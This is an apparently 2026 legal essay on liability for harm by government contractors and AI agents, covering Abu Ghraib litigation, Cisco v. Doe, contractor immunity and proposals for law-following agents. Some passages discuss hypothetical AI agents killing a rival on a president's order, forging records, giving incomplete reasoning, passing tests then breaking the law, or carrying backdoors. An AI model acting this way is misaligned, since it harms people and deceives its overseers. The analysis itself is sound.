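Prosecutions of contractors for violence abroad were still rare enough in 2010 that a general Congressional Research Service report, *Private Security Contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan*, could list the known cases. In 2006 a jury in North Carolina convicted David Passaro, a CIA contractor, of assaulting an Afghan detainee who died after two days of questioning. Don Ayala, who worked with an Army research team in Afghanistan, pleaded guilty to manslaughter for shooting a restrained man who had just set fire to Ayala's colleague, and received probation and a fine. In 2011 a jury in Virginia convicted two men employed by a Blackwater affiliate of involuntary manslaughter over a shooting in Kabul, and they received sentences of about three years or less.

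Prosecutors declined to charge a Blackwater employee whom investigators suspected of killing an Iraqi vice president's guard in 2006. They also charged none of the contractors whom the Army's inquiry had linked to abuse at Abu Ghraib, although military courts convicted 11 soldiers. In the successful prosecutions, an identifiable person had used violence directly, usually in front of witnesses. Someone who sets an AI agent's threshold or approves its purchase fits that pattern much less well.

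### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may be to blame for some of the harm done by machines that learn. We normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible because they can predict what it will do and decide whether to let it. This works for a fixed-rule program, since a programmer wrote each rule and can correct a bad one. A learning machine changes its behaviour with experience, and Matthias thought that neither its maker nor its operator could then predict or control it well enough to deserve blame. In his view, society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody was responsible for some of the harm they did.

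Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007), imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers trying to surrender. Blaming the programmers seems unfair if they warned the army that the weapon could choose badly. The commander sent the aircraft out but did not choose the target. The aircraft chose it, but Sparrow thought punishing a machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. He held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

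Critics reply that people can be responsible for a risk they chose to take, even if they could not foresee the exact result. The owner of a dangerous dog, for example, can be responsible for a bite without knowing in advance who would be bitten. Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that commanders and developers set the limits within which a weapon acts, and share the blame if they set them badly. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), compared the problem to engineering, where regulators decide how reliable a product must be, builders must meet that standard and users must follow the instructions. If all of them do so and someone still dies, the death may be an accident and not a crime.

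The critics' case against a responsibility gap is convincing when officials knew that a system made errors, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender, because they accepted errors that would harm other people. A gap is more plausible when an AI agent fails in a way nobody had seen in testing, after many people had each made a small and reasonable decision. Even where the critics are right, they have shown only that somebody deserves moral blame. A criminal conviction also requires an offence that fits what that person did and knew.

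### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Individuals are easiest to prosecute when they misuse an AI agent deliberately. Federal law treats anyone who wilfully causes a criminal act as having committed it, so an official who tells an agent to order an unlawful killing is in much the same legal position as one who shoots the victim.

Recklessness is the most likely basis for a charge when nobody intended the harm. Under the Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on, a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Suppose an official reads a test report showing that an agent often mistakes one brother for another, then lets it send out patrols without review. If a patrol kills the wrong brother, the report is evidence that the official knew of the danger. The signed risk acceptance that the White House requires for high-impact systems could serve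 as similar evidence. An official who never asked for a test may only have been negligent, which is less often a crime.

A wrongful detention without violence is harder to prosecute. The main federal statute on abuse by officials punishes those who "willfully" deprive someone of constitutional rights. In *Screws v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court said willfulness could include reckless disregard of a clearly defined right. Tolerating a known error rate might not meet that test, especially if the agency's lawyers had approved the system.

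Command responsibility, a doctrine of international criminal law, makes superiors liable for crimes they did not order. A prosecutor must show that the superior had effective control over subordinates, knew or should have known about their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. For civilian superiors, the International Criminal Court requires actual knowledge or conscious disregard of clear warnings. The doctrine applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and under present law software cannot commit one. A commander could still be liable for crimes that human operators commit by misusing an agent. Legislators could extend the doctrine to cover a commander who leaves an agent running after learning that it keeps selecting civilians as targets, though that commander might already be guilty of recklessness or worse.

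Aiding a crime is the most natural charge against a vendor's staff. In US law the helper must generally intend the crime to succeed, while some international tribunals have required only knowledge. In 1946 a British military court sentenced two men to death for supplying poison gas to Nazi concentration camps when they knew the SS was using it to kill people. A developer who sells a general-purpose model has no such knowledge, but an engineer who keeps adjusting a targeting system after learning that a unit uses it to attack civilians comes much closer to having it. The charge also requires that someone else committed the crime, so it would fail against the engineer if an agent caused the deaths through an error and no human committed a crime.

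### Subordinates who cannot be punished

O'Keefe and colleagues are more concerned with crimes that leaders intend. They use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to whoever directs them and avoid breaking the law only when the consequences for that person would be too serious. Human soldiers must disobey clearly unlawful orders, and those who obey them risk prison. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, whom they quote, calls this threat "a very powerful check on executive branch officials".

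The threat of punishment does not give an AI agent the kind of reason to refuse an illegal order that it gives a human contractor. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that an agent trained for loyalty might be more averse to disloyalty than to any legal penalty. AI agents would also be poor sources of evidence. Jeremy Ridgeway, a Blackwater guard, testified against his colleagues after a plea deal, but prosecutors cannot offer an agent a shorter sentence, and its operator may be able to erase its memory.

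In one scenario, set in 2032, a president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election opponent. The agents take control of the opponent's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers. Lawyers disagree about whether this immunity would cover such an order. If it did, and only software had carried out the order, there might be nobody to prosecute.

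In another scenario, an AI warden forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner loses their eyesight. The staff who obey the note have been deceived, so they are probably not guilty of anything, and the prisoner might have no one to sue either.

The threat of prosecution does not always restrain people. It did not stop the shooting in Nisour Square, where the reach of US law was in doubt, or the abuse at Abu Ghraib. A president can also weaken the threat by promising subordinates a pardon. But a leader who wants to commit a serious crime still has to find people willing to risk prosecution and keep quiet about the crime. A leader who could use AI agents as henchmen would need far fewer such people.

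### Agents designed to refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents used by government should refuse illegal acts even when an official orders them. Each agent would be a "legal actor", with duties under the law but not necessarily any rights. They answer the objection that software is only a tool by imagining a knife that could detect when someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade. It would be reasonable to require such a knife to do so. Developers and officials would remain liable themselves and would also have to ensure that their agents followed the law. Kolt similarly argues that AI agents already comply with or break the law in practice, whatever their legal status.

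The proposal is strictest for surveillance, investigation, prosecution, policing and imprisonment. Congress could fund AI agents for this work only if the government first proved, by a specified test, that the agents obeyed a core set of laws. Courts might also set aside directives from agents without such safeguards. Setting aside a directive would help a detainee more than prosecuting the agent later, which would achieve nothing.

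An AI agent should clearly refuse an order to have a citizen jailed for criticising the president. It is harder to say what it should do if the agency's lawyers claim that officers may enter a home on a warrant that no judge has signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would let agents take some legal risk, since an agent that refused whenever the law was unclear would be of little use. An agent could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it in thousands of cases. It could instead predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to ignore the chance of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon, since none of these makes an act lawful.

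Many crimes also depend on what somebody knew or intended. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest treating an agent as knowing whatever information it received, or looking for evidence of intent in its instructions and written reasoning. That reasoning can be incomplete, as Anthropic's tests with hidden hints showed. The agent also has to judge the intentions of the people it works for, often from little information. An agent asked only for a journalist's address cannot tell whether officers plan to deliver a summons or to intimidate the journalist. An official could divide an illegal operation into harmless-looking requests and give each to a different agent.

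Testing may not reveal these weaknesses. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably obey any set of written rules. An agent might follow the law during testing and break it afterwards, or contain a "backdoor" that lets someone switch off its limits with a secret phrase. And if the agency that wants the agent also certifies it, the safeguard will have the same flaw as the certificates that agencies now write for their own contracts.

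The hardest question is whose interpretation of the law an agent should follow. The president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In 2002 that office advised the CIA that waterboarding a detainee would not violate the federal law against torture. An agent designed to accept the office's opinions would have had no legal ground to refuse to take part. An agent that rejected them would be overruling an elected president because of training that a private company had largely controlled. O'Keefe and colleagues have not settled whether Congress could constitutionally require agents to reject such opinions.

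Letting the courts decide avoids some of the problem, but a single district judge could then change the behaviour of every government agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. But many legal limits on the executive never come before a court, so the panels could not rule on them.

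## Whether victims can sue the company

Victims can sue for damages themselves, but they cannot make a prosecutor bring charges or stop a president from pardoning the people a jury convicts. A civil suit also has a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial, and victims can sue the company, which usually has more money than the guard who did the harm.

To win, victims need a cause of action, a legal basis that entitles them to sue. Proving that someone broke the law isn't enough. International law forbids torture, for example, but it does not settle who may claim damages for torture in an American court. If no law gives victims a right to sue, they get nothing even when the court has jurisdiction (the power to hear the case) and the jury believes them, as happened to three Iraqis in August 2026.

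### Eighteen years against CACI

The journalist Salah Al-Ejaili, the middle school head Suhail Al Shimari and the fruit seller Asa'ad Zuba'e were prisoners at Abu Ghraib while CACI's interrogators worked there. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026), CACI's interrogators and US soldiers subjected detainees to sexual assault, forced nudity, dog attacks and prolonged stress positions between October and December 2003.

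Former detainees sued CACI in a federal court in Virginia in 2008. They brought 20 claims, some under state law and some under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 federal law that lets foreigners bring certain cases in US courts. CACI filed more than twenty motions to dismiss, and the case went to the Fourth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, five times before a jury reached a verdict. By then only two conspiracy claims were left, one for torture and one for cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. The trial judge had dismissed the claims that CACI was directly liable for the abuse or had aided it.

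The first trial, in April 2024, ended without a verdict. CACI denied taking part in the abuse and said the Army had been in control (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Al Shimari, et al. v. CACI*). In November 2024 a second jury found the company liable and awarded each of the three men $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, for a total of $42 million.

No other lawsuit by Abu Ghraib victims has reached trial, according to *Victory for Abu Ghraib Torture Survivors* (2026), a statement from the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents the three men. A suit against L-3 Services, which supplied interpreters, ended in a 2012 settlement in which L-3's corporate successor, Engility, paid $5.28 million to 71 former detainees, an average of about $74,000 each. In 2017 James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, psychologists whom the CIA had paid to design its interrogation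 programme, settled on confidential terms with two former prisoners and the family of a third, who had died in custody. Neither settlement required a court to decide whether the defendants were responsible.

On 12 March 2026 the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict against CACI by two votes to one. CACI had argued that American law did not apply to abuse in Iraq. The majority replied that the US-led occupation authority had controlled Abu Ghraib at least as completely as the United States controls Guantánamo Bay. It added that some of the relevant conduct, including the hiring of interrogators and an attempted cover-up, took place in the United States. The court also rejected several defences that CACI based on its work for the military.

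CACI had meanwhile asked the court to make the United States reimburse whatever it had to pay. The Fourth Circuit held that the United States was immune from that claim. If the verdict had stood, CACI would have paid the full amount without any contribution from the government that hired it. An AI vendor might try to avoid this by negotiating for reimbursement in its contract, but US law generally forbids federal agencies from promising to cover unlimited losses.

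### From *Sosa* to *Cisco*

The Alien Tort Statute allows federal courts to hear "any civil action by an alien for a tort only" if the tort, a civil wrong such as assault, violates international law or a US treaty. Congress passed the statute after two incidents involving foreign diplomats embarrassed the young country, but litigants rarely used it for almost 200 years. In 1980 an appeals court let the family of a Paraguayan teenager use it to sue the official they accused of torturing him to death, and many human rights cases followed.

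The Supreme Court first interpreted the Alien Tort Statute in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). It held that the statute only gives courts jurisdiction, but that judges could recognise a few causes of action themselves. The rule of international law at issue had to be as clear and widely accepted as three offences known in the eighteenth century: piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. Judges also had to find that allowing the claim was prudent.

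Humberto Alvarez-Machain, the Mexican doctor who brought the case, lost. Mexicans working for US drug agents had abducted him and held him for less than a day. The Court feared that letting him sue would allow any foreigner to sue over an unlawful arrest anywhere in the world. So even at its broadest, the statute offered little to someone jailed for a few nights because a program misidentified him.

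In 2013 the U.S. Supreme Court went on to exclude claims over most conduct abroad, and in 2018 it excluded claims against foreign companies. In 2021 it ruled that general corporate activity in the United States was not enough to support a claim. On 23 June 2026, in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, a case about surveillance technology, it ruled out nearly all remaining claims.

The plaintiffs in that case are members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, or relatives of members who disappeared. They alleged that Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, designed much of the "Golden Shield", a system for finding Falun Gong members through their internet use. Engineers in California allegedly built software that recognised patterns in members' online activity and later added video surveillance with face recognition. Chinese officials then allegedly used the results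 to arrest members, and used information about their families to pressure them under torture. As described, the software was a decision aid, since officials still made the arrests.

No court has tested these allegations at trial, but some documents support part of them. In *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*, Sherman (2026) reported that, according to a 2008 Cisco presentation, the company's products could identify more than 90 percent of Falun Gong material on the web.

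Writing for six justices, Amy Coney Barrett held that courts may not create new causes of action for violations of international law. She gave two main reasons. First, such cases nearly always affect foreign policy, which belongs to Congress and the president, and only Congress should decide who may sue. Second, Congress had passed a narrower law, the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, and under the Court's recent cases an existing remedy is enough to stop judges from adding another. In *Sosa*, the Court had predicted that judges could safely recognise a few new claims, but Barrett wrote that "this class is a null set."

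Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Kagan and Jackson on this point, argued that the majority had overruled *Sosa* without admitting it. She saw no clear reason why judges could recognise claims for piracy and offences against ambassadors but not for torture, since the statute mentions none of them. She also cited legal opinions from the 1790s that assumed foreigners could sue over other violations, such as the abduction of slaves from Spanish Florida. On foreign policy, she noted that refusing a remedy can offend other countries too, and that Congress and several administrations had already condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong.

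Barrett replied that lawyers in 1789 thought judges discovered such claims, whereas modern lawyers think judges make them. That explains why the Court is more cautious now, but not why it should still allow claims for three old offences and not for torture. The majority argues more convincingly that the ruling matches the Court's recent refusals to create damages claims in other areas.

The Court stressed that it had never approved a new claim under the statute. But it acknowledged in a footnote that many plaintiffs had obtained large settlements, some worth millions of dollars. *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, suggests that the threat of such suits had influenced how companies behaved, and that *Cisco* removes a possible deterrent.

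The reasoning does not depend on how Cisco's technology worked, so it also protects a company that sells a foreign government an AI agent for finding dissidents. The plaintiffs accused Cisco of tailoring its system to a campaign of persecution and knowing what the campaign involved. If a company accused of this is safe from a suit under the statute, so is a developer that makes a general-purpose model and knows much less about its customer.

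### The verdict overturned

After *Cisco*, the Fourth Circuit asked both sides in the Abu Ghraib case what the ruling meant for them. CACI (2026) argued that the court no longer had jurisdiction. The three plaintiffs answered that their claims resembled piracy, one of the offences that survived the ruling, because CACI had committed acts of cruelty for profit, without a government's authority and outside any foreign state's control. The comparison had some basis, since the same court had called the defendants "modern-day pirates" in March, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026).

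On 28 August 2026, the Fourth Circuit reversed the judgment in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026) and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. One judge added that piracy means robbery at sea and that the plaintiffs had never pleaded it. CACI's claim against the United States also fell, because there was no longer anything to reimburse. The court did not question the jury's findings about what had happened at Abu Ghraib.

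"History will show that it was the Supreme Court that denied us justice," Al-Ejaili said in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026). The dismissal is "without prejudice", so the men could in principle file a new suit on another legal basis, but time limits would be a serious obstacle because the events took place in 2003. Common Dreams' *'Correct This Injustice'* (2026) reported that they asked the Supreme Court on 30 November to restore the verdict. Their chances look poor, because the Court had decided *Cisco* six to three only five months earlier.

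### Other routes for victims abroad

The Falun Gong plaintiffs also sued Cisco for assault, battery and false imprisonment under state law, and they are trying to keep those claims in federal court. They argue that the *Cisco* decision removed only judge-made causes of action, that the statute still gives federal courts jurisdiction over torts that violate international law, and that state law can supply the right to sue. Both sides filed briefs on 2 September 2026, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026). Cisco replied that the plaintiffs raised the argument too late and that the Constitution does not let federal courts hear state-law claims on this basis. The post's author, who joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, thinks the text of the statute plainly covers them. If the plaintiffs lose, they may have to start again in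 California state court.

A victim may also recover less under state law. In March, CACI invoked a Virginia law that limits punitive damages to $350,000, and the Fourth Circuit refused to apply the limit only because the claims were federal. The jury had awarded $33 million in punitive damages.

Arnold & Porter's *The End of the ATS Road* (2026) lists the other routes plaintiffs may try: foreign law and three federal statutes in which Congress itself created a right to sue. None of the statutes fits an ordinary AI vendor well.

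| Statute | Who can sue | Main obstacle in a claim against an AI vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Torture Victim Protection Act | Victims of torture, or of killings without trial, under a foreign government's authority | Only individuals can be liable, and *Cisco* ruled out liability for aiding torture |
| Anti-Terrorism Act | US nationals injured by international terrorism | Most state coercion is not terrorism under the act |
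| Trafficking Victims Protection Reauthorization Act | Victims of forced labour or trafficking | The vendor must have taken part in the abuse or knowingly profited from it |

Eight of the nine justices agreed in *Cisco* that the torture statute does not cover people who merely help a torturer. An executive can still be liable for ordering torture, but not for approving the sale of a surveillance system.

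### Constitutional claims at home

People harmed inside the United States can sometimes sue over violations of their constitutional rights. In 1971 the Supreme Court let a man seek damages from federal drug agents who had searched his home without a warrant, although Congress had never authorised such suits. The Court has since refused to allow such suits against private prison companies or their staff.

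John Malesko, the plaintiff in *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001), was serving a federal sentence in a privately run halfway house in New York. He had a heart condition and permission to use the lift, but an employee made him climb the stairs to the fifth floor, and he had a heart attack and fell. The Court held, five to four, that he could not sue the company under the Constitution. It reasoned that the 1971 remedy exists to deter individual officers, and that Malesko could have sued for negligence under state law, where he would have had less to prove.

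That left open whether a prisoner could sue the company's employees. The Court took up that question in *Minneci v. Pollard* (2012). Richard Lee Pollard had hurt both elbows at a federal prison in California run by the company now called GEO Group. He said the staff had forced his arms into painful restraints and denied him proper treatment. The Court ruled eight to one that he could not bring a constitutional claim, because state law already required the staff to take reasonable care. After these two cases, someone ICE detains because of a vendor's faulty software has no constitutional claim for damages against the vendor or its engineers.

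The rule is different when a company works for a state or a city. Section 1983, a federal civil rights law from 1871, lets people sue anyone who violates their federal rights while acting under state authority. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), a Tennessee prisoner said that a private prison company's guards had injured him with restraints that were much too tight. The guards claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. The Supreme Court rejected their claim, five to four. It reasoned that public guards need immunity so that fear of lawsuits doesn't make them timid, but that a private company already has reason to make its guards do the job well because a competitor could replace it. The Court added that a company can buy insurance and reward good staff. The decision applied to a for-profit company that ran a prison with little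 direct supervision by the state.

A vendor might lose immunity for the same reasons, but a claimant would first have to show that the vendor acted under state authority. Selling software to a police force is unlikely to be enough. The claim is stronger if the vendor runs the system itself and chooses whom to flag. People wrongly accused of benefit fraud in Michigan have made this argument about companies behind the state's automated system.

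Most appeals courts also hold a company liable under section 1983 only for its own policies or customs, not for everything its employees do. This rule has protected prison companies from claims over a single violent guard. It might protect a software vendor less, because a matching threshold that the vendor sets for every customer looks much more like a company policy than one guard's violence does. But if the police chose the threshold, the policy would be theirs.

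### Negligence

Negligence is the most promising claim against an AI vendor in the United States, and it does not depend on whether the customer is a federal or a local agency. The claimant must show that the vendor owed them a duty of care, failed in that duty and so caused harm for which the law allows damages.

A man might spend three nights in a cell because a face-matching program confused him with someone else. He never dealt with the vendor, but American courts have long held manufacturers liable to strangers whom their products foreseeably injure. The vendor would argue that it sold the program to trained officers and should not be responsible for how they police. That argument is stronger if the vendor disclosed the error rate and told officers to check every match, and weaker if it knew that the program often confused certain people and didn't say so.

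The vendor would next argue that the officer, not the program, caused the detention. But a user's mistake does not usually excuse a manufacturer that could have predicted it. The claimant could cite the face-recognition experiment by White and colleagues, which showed how often even passport officers make mistakes when they check such a program's matches. If an AI agent picked the man and sent the patrol itself, the vendor would have fewer people to blame. Causation may therefore be easier to prove against the vendor of an agent than against that of a decision aid, unless the agent relied on an old address from the agency.

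Victims may find it hardest to prove a harm that the law compensates. False imprisonment covers the loss of liberty itself, but it generally requires an intention to confine someone, which the vendor did not have. In negligence, courts usually require physical injury or some other serious harm. A broken arm during the arrest or a missed dose of insulin would probably qualify, but three nights in a cell might not.

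If the claim survives a motion to dismiss, the claimant can demand documents from the vendor, including test results and logs that the Freedom of Information Act may not cover. These documents could be as valuable as the damages. But CACI's long series of motions shows how much a well-funded company can spend to keep a case from a jury, and few people held for three nights in a cell would find a lawyer to fight such a company. A company working for the government may also have defences based on its orders or on federal law. The Supreme Court denied prisoners like Pollard a constitutional claim because they could sue under state law, so a defence that also defeats state-law claims could leave them with no claim at all.

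Vendors can object that liability would make them pay for an agency's choices, and that some would stop selling to the police. The objection is fair when the agency ignored the instructions or gave the system bad data. But if the fault is in the model, the vendor is often the only party that can find and fix it, and liability gives the vendor a reason to.

### Defective products

A product liability claim can be easier to win than a negligence claim, because the central question is whether the product was defective, and for some defects the claimant need not prove carelessness. But American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind a risk score that New Jersey judges used to help make bail decisions, after a man the court had released allegedly murdered her son. The score applied fixed rules to nine facts about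 each defendant. A federal appeals court held that the score was not a product under New Jersey law, because it was neither a tangible object nor a commercial good.

Courts might treat a commercial AI agent differently. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against Character Technologies, which makes a chatbot app, to proceed to the extent that it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its messages. An agent that sends a patrol to the wrong house does more than express an idea, so the reasoning in *Rodgers* would fit it poorly.

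The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving fault, even if someone else bought it. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, so a claimant could sue the developer of a defective model used in a vendor's AI agent.

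The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover the loss of liberty, and a privacy violation or discrimination is not by itself grounds for a claim. If an agent sent the police to a man's house and they injured him, he could therefore sue the vendor under the directive. If he spent three nights in a cell but came out unharmed, he would need a fault-based claim under national law instead. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

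A claimant would still have to show that the software was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. One wrong match may not be enough, since people don't expect face recognition to be perfect. But once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the vendor to disclose its evidence, and if the vendor refuses, the court must presume a defect. The court can also presume a defect if one seems likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. These rules help claimants when only the vendor holds the logs.

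Unless national law provides otherwise, a manufacturer is still not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence might protect a vendor whose agent failed in a way that no available test could have revealed, much like the cases in which Matthias thought nobody would be responsible. But the defect must have remained undiscoverable for as long as the manufacturer controlled the product, for example by supplying updates. A vendor that keeps updating an agent would therefore lose the defence once the defect became discoverable.

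## When government orders protect the company

A vendor sued for negligence may argue that it only followed a government agency's orders. American courts often accept this defense from federal contractors. Without it, a company would have to choose between breaking its contract and paying damages, and it might refuse the work or charge more for the risk. It also seems unfair to blame a company for the government's decision. But the government may be immune from the same claim, in which case neither the agency nor the company is liable for the harm.

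### A riverbank and a helicopter hatch

The older of the two main doctrines comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). The government had hired a construction company to build dikes that would make the Missouri River easier to navigate, and the redirected water washed away almost 100 acres of the Yearsley family's farm. The family accepted that the government had authorised and directed all of the work, and the Supreme Court held that the company owed them nothing. Under the doctrine, a contractor that carries out the government's will is liable only if it exceeded its authority or if the government did not validly give it that authority.

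The Yearsleys could still seek payment from the government, because the Constitution requires it to pay for property it takes. The Court noted that landowners could claim that payment in a separate federal court. The Constitution does not similarly guarantee payment for lost liberty, so moving responsibility from the company to the government is riskier for a detainee than for a landowner.

The second doctrine concerns products. A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash during a training exercise, and his father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward because water pressure can hold an outward-opening hatch shut. But the government's contract required the hatch to open outward. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Court held 5–4 that federal law can displace, or preempt, a state-law injury claim in such a case.

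No statute gave manufacturers this protection, so the Court derived it from the government's own legal protection. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for many injuries, but not for those caused by officials' policy choices, and choosing a helicopter design is one of these. If the manufacturer had to pay for that choice, it would pass the cost on to the government through higher prices.

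Under *Boyle*, a manufacturer is protected from a claim about a defective design if it meets three conditions:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the manufacturer warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Without the third condition, a manufacturer would have a reason to hide a danger until the government had approved the design. The Court also gave examples of companies that would remain liable. If the government buys a stock model with a bad hatch, it hasn't chosen the hatch. If it orders an air conditioner and specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can deliver that capacity and still include a safety feature that state law requires.

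Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that contractors had long lobbied Congress for such a defence and Congress had never passed one. The father was also in a worse position than the Yearsleys, because he would have nobody left to sue if the manufacturer won. A 1950 ruling generally bars the families of service members from suing the government over deaths that arise from military service.

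### Protection for the whole battlefield

The Federal Tort Claims Act also preserves the government's immunity for the military's combat activities in wartime. That exception does not mention contractors, but several appeals courts used the reasoning in *Boyle* to extend it to them.

In the leading case, *Saleh v. Titan Corp.* (2009), former Abu Ghraib detainees sued CACI and Titan, a supplier of interpreters. The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for both companies. It held that federal law preempts an injury claim if the contractor was integrated into combat activities over which the military kept command authority. The majority wanted to keep injury law off the battlefield altogether, so that commanders would not have to worry about lawsuits.

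This test depended on the company's place in the chain of command, not on whether anyone had ordered the abuse. It protected CACI because the company was under military command, even though the military had barely supervised it. Merrick Garland, then a judge on that court, dissented. He argued that *Boyle* protects contractors that do what the government requires, and that nobody claimed the government had required these contractors to abuse detainees.

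Other appeals courts adopted versions of the same rule, including the Fourth Circuit in 2014. The Second Circuit adopted a narrower version in 2021, in a case against a company that provided air traffic control in Afghanistan. The court asked whether the conduct at issue could reasonably count as the military's own.

### Detainees who cleaned for GEO

GEO Group runs an immigration detention centre for ICE in Aurora, Colorado. Alejandro Menocal, a detainee there in 2014, sued GEO on behalf of everyone affected by two of its work policies. Under one, detainees had to clean the common areas without pay, and those who refused faced penalties of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. Under the other, GEO paid detainees a dollar a day for jobs such as cooking and laundry. Menocal claimed that the first policy broke a federal ban on forced labour and that the second unjustly enriched GEO under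 Colorado law.

GEO invoked *Yearsley*, saying that ICE had authorised and directed both policies. In 2022 Judge John Kane found nothing in the contract requiring GEO to adopt them. GEO had developed the policies itself and, in Kane's words, "far exceeded its contractual obligations". GEO appealed immediately, although a losing party normally must wait until the case ends.

In *GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal et al*, decided on 25 February 2026, all nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that GEO had to wait until after the trial to appeal. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion distinguishes a defence from an immunity. A company that raises a defence argues that it acted lawfully, and a court has to hear the case to decide whether it did. An immunity protects even a defendant who broke the law, and it includes a right not to stand trial, which a later appeal could not restore. *Yearsley* is a defence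 because it protects only contractors that acted lawfully. Kagan added that the government's immunity does not pass to the companies that work for it. The Trump administration had supported Menocal's side on this question.

Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but thought Kagan's distinction too simple. He pointed out that qualified immunity is a right to avoid trial, even though it often depends on whether an official broke the law.

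The ruling makes it harder for a contractor to delay a case by appealing before trial. GEO's appeal had stopped this case from December 2022 to March 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Menocal v. The GEO Group, Inc.* A contractor can still win on *Yearsley* before trial if the evidence about its orders is clear. But if it loses that argument, it generally has to go through the trial before appealing, and meanwhile it may have to hand over documents that show what the agency told it to do.

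GEO tried again in April to get an early appeal, according to Law360's *Menocal et al v. The GEO Group, Inc*, and the detainees told Kane that the company wanted to reargue a question it had already lost. In May, Kane agreed to let jurors visit the centre so they could judge conflicting testimony about solitary confinement. The Gazette's *Federal judge green-lights jury visit to Aurora detention center in forced-labor lawsuit* reported that ICE first opposed the visit two days before the hearing.

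GEO and the detainees agreed to settle on 2 November, the day the trial was due to start. *GEO Group Settles Aurora Detainee Forced Labor Class Action* (Levine, 2026) reports that the terms are not public and still need the court's approval. No jury has decided whether GEO's cleaning policy was forced labour.

### The bombing at Bagram

In November 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, wearing a suicide vest, walked towards a Veterans Day race at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan. Nayeb was a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor Corporation. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, tried to question him, Nayeb set off the bomb. It killed five people and wounded 17. Hencely survived with a fractured skull and brain injuries.

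The military had approved Nayeb for the job, although it knew of his past involvement with the Taliban, because it wanted contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible. It also required Fluor to escort workers like Nayeb outside their work sites and keep them in constant view. The Army's investigation found that Fluor relied instead on a sign-out system run by another Afghan employee, and Nayeb went unnoticed for nearly an hour. Fluor's lax supervision had also let Nayeb borrow tools his job did not require and use them to build the bomb on the base.

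Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The Fourth Circuit ruled that federal law preempted the claim because Fluor's work was part of combat activities under military command. For this ruling, the court assumed that Fluor had disobeyed the military's instructions.

On 22 April, the Supreme Court overturned that ruling by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that no statute or constitutional provision blocked the suit. He compared Fluor's contract to the one for the air conditioner. The military had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but it had not told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised, so Fluor could have obeyed both the military and state law. Thomas noted that Congress has expressly protected some contractors, such as those that test atomic weapons, and that the Pentagon warned contractors in 2008 not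 to expect the government's immunity to cover their own wrongdoing.

Thomas also denied that the Constitution keeps every claim about a war out of court. In 1804 the Court made a navy captain, George Little, pay for seizing a Danish ship. Little had followed orders, but the Court held him liable because the orders went beyond what Congress had allowed.

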